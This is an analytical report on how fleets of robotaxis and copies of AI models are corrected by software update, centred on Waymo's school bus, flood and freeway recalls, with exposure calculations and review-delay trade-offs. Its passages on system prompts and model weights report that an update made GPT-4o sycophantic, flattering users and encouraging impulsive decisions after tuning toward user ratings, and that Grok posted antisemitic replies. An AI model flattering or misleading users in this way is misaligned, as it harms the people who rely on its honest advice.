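# Correcting deployed AI systems and robots by software update, and the risk that one update makes them all fail

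## What an update changes in a deployed machine

When machines run the same software, an engineer can correct a fault once and send the correction to all of them, whereas an employer has to retrain people one at a time. A mistake in the software reaches every machine in the same way. A software release dated 20 August 2025 led some robotaxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, to drive on past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists 3,067 cars with the fault, all capable of driving without a human. Waymo sent a corrected release to all of them between 5 and 17 November.

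In this report, a unit is one deployed machine or one running copy of an AI model. A fleet is all the units that get their software from the same source. An update is any change to what those units run, including program code, maps, settings files and written instructions. An over-the-air update arrives by network, without a visit to a workshop. Waymo's November release was also a hotfix, an update made outside the normal schedule to correct one fault. The August release had caused a regression, meaning that something that worked before the update failed after it.

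### What a fleet shares and where its units differ

Units in a fleet are never quite identical. Waymo's cars carry either the fifth or the sixth generation of its driving system, work in different cities and may run different releases while an update spreads. They also drive on different roads, so a fault that every car has may appear in only a few. Waymo's filings list the share of cars with the defect as 100% even where only a handful had shown it, because any of the others would presumably have done the same in the same spot.

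Differences between copies of a chatbot are harder to see. Every user of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, may be talking to a copy of one model with one default personality, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly users at 500 million in spring 2025. The copies differ in the conversation so far and in what the system has stored about the user. The servers they run on can differ too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google and aims for equal quality on all of them. It did not meet that aim in August 2025, when a routing error sent some requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine load-balancing change, 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server,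 so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others got none. A separate fault affected only servers with Google's chips. The complaints contradicted one another, which slowed the diagnosis. A test on one copy may therefore reveal little about the same model on other hardware.

### Operating limits and maps

Engineers can change a deployed system at several layers. Transmitting a change is seldom the slowest step, so the layers below are ordered roughly from fastest to slowest by how long a new change takes to prepare and check.

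The fastest change alters where and when the driving software may operate and leaves the software itself alone. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded by using weather controls and map edits to withdraw service at times and places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. The change covered all 3,791 cars on the day of the incident.

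Waymo's Field Safety Committee can impose such limits, and so can a regulator. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A limit's effect is easier to predict than that of any other change, since a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. However, limits reduce service, and they must be wide enough to cover the hazard, which for floods means predicting where water will collect.

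Chatbot developers have similar tools. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out an incident-response framework for AI models that prove dangerous after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the framework's measures: restricting particular users, how often they may call the model, features and kinds of use, and, at the extreme, shutting the model down.

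### Configuration and data files

A configuration file holds settings that a program reads as it runs. People who run the product can usually change these settings without changing the program or the model. Maps are similar data files, so there is no sharp line between configuration and operating limits.

The effect of changing a setting can be hard to predict, even when the setting's meaning is plain. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, in March 2026, the company lowered the default for how much its programming assistant, Claude Code, reasons before answering. It changed the default from high to medium because long waits had made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results and much shorter delays. Users complained that the assistant had become less intelligent, and most of them stayed on the new default even after Anthropic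 made the setting more visible. The company reversed the change after about five weeks. It had predicted the direction of the effect correctly but misjudged how much users would mind. Other errors in settings are simple mistakes. The fault on Google's chips in August 2025 began with a wrong configuration and occasionally put a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of an English answer.

### System prompts and filters

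A system prompt is the standing instructions that the operator gives a language model before the user's messages. Filters are separate programs that screen what goes into the model or comes out of it. The operator can rewrite a prompt in a text editor and put the new version into effect within hours, without training the model further.

The best-known example is a late April 2025 update to ChatGPT's model GPT-4o that made it sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Simon Willison published the old and new wording in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt had told the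 model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference".

The effect of a prompt instruction is hard to predict from its wording, even though anyone can read it. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that capped the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. The company later ran broader tests, removing prompt lines one at a time, and one of these tests showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after release. A few lines can do far more harm. In July 2025 stray instructions led xAI's chatbot Grok to post antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) covers the episode.

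### Program code

Program code consists of explicit instructions that engineers write and can read, so they can often trace a fault to particular lines. Faults are harder to find when they come from interactions between parts that are not obviously wrong on their own. For example, Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses. The August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the combination made a car waiting for a school bus move off as though it were blocking the bus.

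The company's engineers make changes at this layer, and they review and test the code before release to predict the effects. These checks miss some bugs. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program discard it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and the company needed over a week to find the cause. Changes to code also take longer to release than changes to a prompt. Waymo's committee approved the school bus hotfix on 30 October 2025, the first cars received it on 5 November after validation, and the last received it on 17 November.

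### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. A large model has billions of them, and no single one stands for a rule such as "do not flatter", so developers almost always change them by further training rather than by hand. Fine-tuning means training an existing model on a smaller set of examples to alter its behaviour. OpenAI says it first fine-tunes a base model on examples of ideal responses, then has the model write answers, scores them with a set of reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Only someone who has the weights and enough computing power to train them can do this.

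That procedure produced the sycophantic GPT-4o. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Before release, the model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. Developers can predict the effects of new weights only by measuring the model's behaviour, so they tend to miss effects they have not thought to measure.

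Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell which layer contains a fault. During the GPT-4o episode, an OpenAI employee quoted by Willison blamed the system prompt. A few days later, the company gave a fuller account and attributed the problem mainly to training. Faults in robotaxis can be similarly hard to locate, because their software mixes written code with neural networks. Waymo's remedy for one freeway fault in June 2026 included better recognition of construction zones, but the company did not specify in its filing whether that meant retrained networks, new code or both.

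### Restriction, rollback and repair

News reports tend to use "fix" for three different operations. A restriction keeps units out of situations where the fault does harm, but leaves the fault in place. A rollback returns units to an earlier software version. A repair removes the fault and keeps the affected function.

Engineers can roll back an update without understanding the fault. OpenAI began returning ChatGPT to the previous GPT-4o on the Monday after the faulty release and finished in about 24 hours, well before it had worked out what went wrong. Model weights are the slowest layer to repair, but they can be quick to roll back because the old ones already exist. In September 2025 Anthropic withdrew new text-generation code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers had been unable to reproduce the suspected fault in that model. But a rollback also discards the update's improvements,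 and it needs an earlier version that lacks the fault. Waymo had such a version for the school bus behaviour, which dated from a single release. It probably had none for the freeway fault, since NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) dates the affected software back to March 2022.

Waymo responded to that fault by alternately restricting its cars and repairing their software. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put operational measures in place. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and the committee restricted freeway driving again. Waymo began sending out a software repair on 16 June, started to resume freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29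 June. Rivers writes that there were eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none causing a collision or injury. After California's ban Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, and at the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

Legal terms blur the difference further. A recall is a manufacturer's formal declaration of a safety defect and its remedy, which may be only a software update. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026. One concerned intersections where police direct traffic, and the company had completed that update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other covered 4,488 cars and concerned closed freeway lanes, for which only the restriction was in force. The completion rate, the share of recalled units that have received the remedy, can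 mislead in the same way. In the flood recall, every car had the interim remedy on the first day, but the final remedy did not yet exist. A restriction still reduces exposure, the number of units with a fault multiplied by the time they operate with it, provided the fault matters only in the situations the restriction rules out.

### The idea in writing on digital minds

The idea that software minds could share improvements predates robotaxi fleets. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) points out that a digital mind can be copied with only more hardware, whereas a human needs two or three decades before doing productive work. It adds that if skills come in separable modules, a mind that has mastered one "could share it with all the others". Sotala also imagined testing modifications on thousands or even millions of copies and deleting the copies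 that turned out badly, but acknowledged that some changes might cause long-term problems that nobody had seen.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a similar list, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Under "duplicability", Bostrom noted that software can be copied exactly, quickly and any number of times. Under "memory sharing", he pictured a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each has everything any of them learned in the previous hour. Under "editability", he said only that software is easier to experiment on than living brains, for example by adding neurons to a simulated brain. He did not claim that an experimenter would know in advance which edit cures a given fault.

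Correcting a fleet requires software that can be both copied and edited. Copying works much as the two authors expected, but it spreads a bad edit as well as a good one, which neither list of advantages discusses. Editing has held up less well. Sotala warned that most of the advantages he described, including the transfer of skills, depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, and would shrink the less this is true. The weights of a neural network are easy to modify but hard to understand. Later writers have argued from the same premises that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people, and Paul Scharre has argued from them that autonomous weapons could all fail at once.

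Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, argued in Robohub's *The paradox on robocar accidents* (2018) that a human accident shows something about how people have accidents, while each robocar accident shows developers a way in which robocars "will never have an accident again". He conceded that this was not entirely true. He expected it to hold best when a car perceives the road correctly but makes the wrong decision, and less well when a neural network does the driving, because retraining might fix the exact mistake but not similar ones. According to Waymo, its freeway fault involved both perception and decision, because the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The June repair addressed both causes, but cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

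## From the first fault to a repaired fleet: Waymo and the school buses

Correcting a fault in a fleet takes five stages. Detection lasts from the fault's first effect in service until somebody recognises that something is wrong. Diagnosis is the search for the cause, and repair is writing a change that removes it. In validation, engineers test whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else. Deployment lasts from the first unit that receives the change to the last. The stages can overlap, and if the fault turns up again after deployment, the engineers return to diagnosis. Waymo's school bus recall illustrates all five stages well because the company had to give the regulator a dated chronology.

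The length of each stage determines how much exposure builds up. If N(t) is the number of units operating with the fault at time t, the exposure is the area under the curve of N from the fault's arrival to the last repair:

E = ∫ N(t) dt

Exposure is the same, 10,000 vehicle-days, whether a thousand cars drive with a fault for ten days or a hundred cars drive with it for a hundred days. When a fault arrives with an update, the number of affected vehicles rises to the size of the whole fleet and stays there until the fix starts to go out. Each day spent detecting the fault, diagnosing it, repairing it or validating the fix then adds one vehicle-day for every vehicle in the fleet. A day of deployment adds about half as much on average, because the number of unrepaired vehicles is falling.

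### Eight weeks in autumn 2025

Waymo deployed the faulty release of 20 August 2025 broadly in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, the hinged stop sign on its side. Nobody issued a ticket, but Waymo's own monitoring picked up the event, according to its recall report to NHTSA. Waymo identified it only later as the first known case of the fault.

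Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars drove past school buses. A single such event could have had many causes. The engineers traced the fault to the August release's new way of predicting other road users, and wrote the correction before the end of October. Waymo gave no separate dates for detection, diagnosis and repair, but together they took 38 days, from 22 September to 30 October, when the Field Safety Committee decided to release a hotfix.

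People outside the company had noticed too. In September the television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus in Atlanta, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October, citing media reports, in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Detection was close to automatic in Austin, where the school district, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026), had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024. Cities without such cameras would have had more trouble noticing the fault.

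Validation took at most six days and deployment twelve. Waymo sent the update out in steps, which takes some days longer but limits the damage if the update is faulty. Waymo owns every car, so it did not have to wait for private owners to install it.

The formal recall came after the hotfix. On 24 November, a week after the last car had received it, the head of NHTSA's defects office sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asking whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall put the fault on the public record but did not shorten anyone's exposure to it, because every car already had the hotfix.

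### About 153,000 vehicle-days

For 44 days, from 22 September to 5 November, all 3,067 cars had the fault. Over the next 12 days, the number of faulty cars fell to zero. If it fell at a steady rate, those 12 days are equivalent to 6 days with the whole fleet affected. The total exposure is then 3,067 × (44 + 6), or about 153,000 vehicle-days.

| Stage | Dates (2025) | Days | Vehicle-days | Share |
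|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, diagnosis and repair | 22 September to 30 October | 38 | 117,000 | 76% |
| Validation | 30 October to 5 November | 6 | 18,000 | 12% |
| Deployment | 5 to 17 November | 12 | 18,000 | 12% |

Three quarters of the exposure had built up before the committee made its decision. If Waymo had updated every car at once on 5 November, it would have cut the exposure by only 12%, largely because over-the-air delivery had already made deployment short. If each car had needed a workshop visit, with the visits spread evenly over a year, deployment alone would have added about 560,000 vehicle-days. When delivery is this fast, most of the remaining gains come from noticing and understanding faults sooner.

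The total number of vehicle-days depends on where the count starts, because the fault was in the cars before anyone saw it. Counting from 15 September, as a stand-in for "mid-September", gives about 175,000. If the release also spread steadily between 20 August and that date, the total is nearer 215,000. The size of the fleet is uncertain too. NHTSA estimated it at 2,000 when it opened its investigation, and cars parked in a depot posed no danger.

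A vehicle-day is also a crude unit for this fault, which matters only when a car meets a stopped school bus. Mileage is a little better. NPR reports that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, or about 14 million miles over the equivalent of 50 full days. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, but the true rate of violations was probably higher, since a camera or police officer has to catch a violation for it to be cited.

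### More than one cause

The recall report explains the events that Waymo attributed to the August release, but not all the others. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases, the first in May 2025, three months before that release. If the faulty behaviour appeared only with the August software, as Waymo stated, the May case had a different cause.

Video of the six cases also shows different manoeuvres. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), in at least three cases the car crossed a double yellow line to go around the bus, and in the others it slowed or stopped briefly and then continued. The slowing and stopping fit the recall report well, since the fault made a car that was already yielding decide that it was in the way. Going around a bus fits the report less clearly. NHTSA told Waymo that, in the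 Atlanta incident that prompted the federal investigation, the car came out of a side street on the bus's right, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and then turned left around it. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* dates this incident to 22 September, the same day as the first known event in Waymo's chronology. The two accounts may describe the same event or different ones.

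By late November 2025, Austin's school district had counted 19 cases and Atlanta's had counted six. The total of 25 was about twice the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. Missing paperwork may explain part of the gap, but this is unlikely in Atlanta, where the police had issued six notices of violation. Austin's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told Ekbatani that some of the cars had not stopped for the bus at all, which is not what the recall report describes.

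Waymo's wording allows for causes other than the software fault. Its engineers had investigated an *increased* rate of passing buses, so the rate before the increase was presumably above zero. The company said the fault had "contributed" to the incidents, and included other improvements to behaviour around school buses in the same update. The 153,000 vehicle-days therefore measure exposure to only one fault. Before that fault appeared, the cars already had at least one other weakness around school buses, which the hotfix did not necessarily remove.

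### After the hotfix

On 5 November Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since that letter. These violations do not necessarily show that the hotfix failed, because deployment only began on 5 November and some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. The last citation that Waymo attributed to the fault came on 14 November, three days before deployment ended. That timing is consistent with the hotfix having worked on that fault, but it depends on Waymo's own judgment of which citations the fault caused.

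Old software cannot explain the later violations. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* put the district's count of violations at 20 on 5 December, and by mid-January it had reached 24. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh said "another two or three violations" followed. A test of that length can show whether a car recognises different makes of bus, but it covers few of the situations in traffic, where other vehicles move around the bus and block the view.

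The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as believing that the updates had raised performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers".

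That may be true. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by people, and riders who cannot get a robotaxi may well travel with a human driver instead. However, a fair comparison would require data on how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus, which the count of violations does not include. The district's request did not depend on the comparison, because the district had asked for a guarantee and the violations had continued.

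On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant answered its question incorrectly. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, described the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 in the morning, within the hours the district had wanted kept clear, the empty Waymo met a school bus coming the other way on East Oltorf Street. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth human-driven car went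 by, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed, bringing the total to six vehicles, five of them with human drivers.

The November hotfix could not have prevented this. The car had yielded, and it drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo could respond by training its assistants, showing them better video, or changing the software so that a car keeps waiting when its sensors detect flashing lights. Only the software change would reach every car at once. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause and is also examining the other Austin cases, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

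### The regulator returns to the remedy

NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 with a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished deploying the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents.

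The rate of incidents per mile could have fallen a great deal after the remedy even though most of the incidents came later, because the fleet had grown and the two periods are very unequal. The first known event came only eight weeks before the end of deployment, while nearly a year passed between the end of deployment and the query. Still, Waymo's cars could pass stopped school buses even after the November 2025 update, whether because the original fault survived in some form or because of other causes, such as the wrong answer in January.

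Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Those eight months include the summer holidays, and some incidents may not have led to citations. Still, Austin's cameras catch thousands of drivers a year, so repeated violations there would probably have been noticed. If the cars did largely stop passing buses in March, later changes were probably partly responsible. In that case, the correction took about half a year from the first known event, not the eight weeks given in the recall report.

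The query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall, and Reuters does not explain the difference. The 3,067 recalled vehicles were the cars capable of driverless operation that ran the faulty software. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an unrelated investigation, gave the same number as an estimate of the fifth-generation fleet. The query most likely counts only the recalled cars that Waymo still operates. It probably does not count all the company's fifth-generation cars, since a recall in June 2026 included 3,871 of them.

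### Floods: a restriction on the first day

Waymo handled its 2026 flood and freeway faults in a different order, restricting its cars first and working on repairs afterwards. On 20 April, an empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, which swept it into Salado Creek. Waymo restricted the whole fleet that day. If it had waited for a repair, every car would have kept driving with the fault for months. On 11 May, NHTSA reminded the company in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that it had not yet described a final remedy.

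The restriction proved too narrow within a month. During heavy rain in Atlanta in May, one car stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. Another drove onto flooded streets several times and left its passenger, a newspaper reporter, stranded. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) describes both incidents and Waymo's response. The company paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, and said it would limit access to areas where flash floods could occur. The April limits had concerned higher-speed roads, so they may not have applied to the Atlanta streets. Engineers who restrict a fleet before finishing the diagnosis have to guess how far the fault extends, and Waymo's engineers seem to have underestimated it.

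On 18 November, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and held up traffic, and Waymo paused service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This was not necessarily the recalled fault, since a car that gets stuck may be behaving more cautiously than one that drives on into deep water. But seven months after the first restriction, Waymo was still dealing with floods by taking its cars off the road.

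### Freeways: a repair that did not hold

The first Phoenix incident happened on 11 April and the other five on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee took up the freeway fault on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had measures in place to make the cars better aware of planned closures. Those measures did not prevent the Bay Area incidents of 18 May, and within a day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes.

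Waymo began sending out the software repair on 16 June, 28 days after the second restriction. Without that restriction, 3,871 cars could have used freeways with the fault during those 28 days, adding about 108,000 vehicle-days of possible exposure to the fault. According to NHTSA, the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone.

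It was not enough. According to Waymo's later filing, as summarised in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, eight cars failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles between 1 October and 6 November. Three of them entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. The dates of these two incidents come from The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

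Waymo narrowed its freeway operations on 6 November to keep its cars away from closures. Three days later, three more drove into coned-off lanes, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports. The company added further limits on 10 and 11 November, and by the 11th all 4,488 cars had the interim remedy. California barred the company's robotaxis from freeways the same day. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work. Until then, the company can keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

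The failed repair probably added more exposure to the fault than the restriction had prevented. From 29 June, when the last car received the June software, to 11 November is 135 days. If the fault survived in all 3,871 cars, that is more than 520,000 vehicle-days, over three times the school bus figure. Many of those cars will have spent little time on freeways, and the repair may have made each encounter with a closed lane safer. Even so, a repair that engineers wrongly believe to be complete adds a risk that a slow repair does not, because it leads them to lift the restriction.

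### Police directing traffic

Waymo's other November recall, for intersections where police direct traffic by hand, looks more like the school bus case. Waymo had finished the repair before it filed, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times. The fault had caused a collision on 8 May 2026 (date from TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*). A Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection cleared, the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo concluded that the software did not retain an instruction once the person giving it was out of sight.

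Waymo completed the update on 6 November, 182 days after the crash. By Waymo's dates, that is more than three times as long as the school bus correction took. Neither outlet mentions any restriction on the cars in the meantime. A restriction would have been hard to design, because a company can close freeways to its cars or look up school hours, but cannot know in advance at which intersection an officer will step into the road.

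## Getting a finished fix approved and onto every machine

Waymo needed nobody's permission to release its school bus fix and owned every car that needed it, so deployment took only twelve days. Most manufacturers have less control. They may need approval from a regulator or a military customer before releasing a fix, they then depend on owners to install it, and there are some copies of their software that they cannot update at all.

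### Permission to release

A carmaker in the United States decides for itself when a fix is ready. Once it concludes that a fault is a safety defect, it must notify the regulator, NHTSA, within five working days and generally has to repair the vehicles free of charge, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Because the five days run from the company's own conclusion, the notice can come long after the repair. In 2024, for example, some of Waymo's cars had trouble detecting chains, gates and similar barriers. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update* reports that all 1,212 cars had the corrected software by 26 December 2024. Waymo submitted its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* 137 days later, on 12 May 2025.

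Countries that apply UN Regulation 156, including those of the European Union, control vehicle updates at two points. First, an approval authority audits the maker's procedures for tracking the software on each vehicle and for testing and securely delivering updates. The resulting certificate lasts three years. Second, the maker must check whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, such as braking or steering. The maker can release the update immediately unless it does, in which case the authority must first extend the approval. The regulation sets no deadline for that decision. It also requires a vehicle to return to its previous software, or to a safe state, if an installation fails.

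Under China's rules, which its industry ministry and market regulator tightened in a joint notice in February 2025, a carmaker must file each over-the-air update with the ministry before releasing it. Minor updates can go out once filed, but an update that changes the technical parameters in the vehicle's product permit must wait until the ministry amends the permit, and one that adds a high level of automated driving needs the ministry's approval. A carmaker that uses an update to fix a safety defect must also file it as a recall, so it is less able than an American company to make the repair first and report it months later.

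The procedure for medical devices is slower. In the United States, a maker needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For the most common type of application, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the maker takes to answer questions. Since December 2022, the law has let makers get foreseeable changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can later make those changes without new clearance. A plan might allow the maker to retrain a tumour-detection program on images from a new type of scanner, provided the program's accuracy stays above a stated level.

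The EU's AI Act similarly requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. Many providers carry out the assessment themselves, so the delay depends on how thorough they are. Others need an outside body to do it. Cars come mainly under vehicle law. A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so OpenAI could rewrite ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night without anyone else's approval.

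The FDA's plans and the EU exemption both suit planned improvements better than hotfixes, because a maker that could have described a fault in advance would probably have removed it. Under FDA guidance from 2017, however, a software change that only returns a device to its cleared specification usually needs no new clearance. A maker can show fairly easily that a change to a few lines of code does only this, but after retraining a neural network it has to measure the device's performance again.

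### What a review costs

While a reviewer examines a fix, the whole fleet keeps running with the old fault. Suppose the review takes d days. Let p be the probability that the fix is itself harmful and c the probability that the review catches a harmful fix. Without the review, the fleet would run with a harmful fix for D days, and each of those days would do r times as much damage as a day with the old fault. The review then reduces the expected damage if

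p × c × D × r > d

The size of the fleet doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both the harm caused by waiting and the harm the review prevents. Suppose that one fix in twenty is harmful, that the review catches half of the harmful ones, and that a harmful fix would stay in the fleet for 50 days, roughly the figure for the school bus fault. If the old and new faults are equally bad, the review is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.25 days. If the new fault would be 40 times as bad, a 50-day review would prevent as much harm as it caused. These probabilities are invented, but they show why one waiting period cannot suit every product. A long review makes sense where the known fault is mild and a bad update could be disastrous.

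A long review is easier to accept when a restriction keeps the old fault from doing harm, because the main remaining drawback is the lost service.

Reviews that take months also give makers a reason to bundle many corrections into one release. The corrections that are ready first then wait for the others, and the larger release is harder to test.

### Military software

In armed forces, the purchasing process often slows corrections. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) argues that the way militaries buy software makes accidents more likely. They typically use a "waterfall" process, in which a contractor completes the requirements, design, development and testing in sequence before delivering the system. The soldiers or sailors who will operate it have little say until the end, when changing the design is expensive. Some faults therefore stay in the system although everyone involved knows about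 them. Ding cites an engineering psychologist who tested an early control panel for the Patriot air defence system and said that an insect could land on it and change the settings. The Army had already spent the money and sent the panel to the troops anyway.

Ding expects this to persist because established contractors could lose business under a more flexible process and many procurement officials have spent their careers with the old one. He studies four cases. Three are accidents, including the 2017 collision of the destroyer *USS John McCain* with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. In the fourth, the 2021 airlift from Kabul, the US military used software from a unit that worked in short cycles with its users, which Ding finds reduced the risks. These cases can show how the purchasing process contributes to accidents, but not how many corrections it delays or by how long.

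Ding introduces his argument with an example of a correction that came too late. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer made a tiny rounding error in measuring time, and the error grew for as long as the computer ran without a restart. Ding notes that specialists knew of the problem and had written a patch, but did not prioritize it because they doubted that crews would run the computer for that long.

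Congress's auditors investigated the Patriot failure at Dhahran in a 1992 report, *Patriot Missile Defense*. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and its clock was off by a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for the Scud in the wrong place. The Army had begun sending out corrected software on 16 February, but it had to travel to each site by air and road in wartime, and it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Meanwhile, the Army had warned crews that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but had not told them how long was too long.

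This chronology supports only part of Ding's argument. The programmers would probably have learned how long the computers really ran if they had been in closer contact with the crews. But they wrote the patch within days of getting the evidence, and the last delay was in transporting it. It might have arrived in time over a network connection.

### Getting cars to a workshop

A US carmaker must notify registered owners by first-class mail within 60 days of reporting a defect. For most recalls, the owner then has to take the car to a dealer, and many never do. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports an average completion rate of 65.8%, weighted by recall size, for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022 and had at least five quarters of progress reports. About a third of the vehicles were therefore still unrepaired after more than a year.

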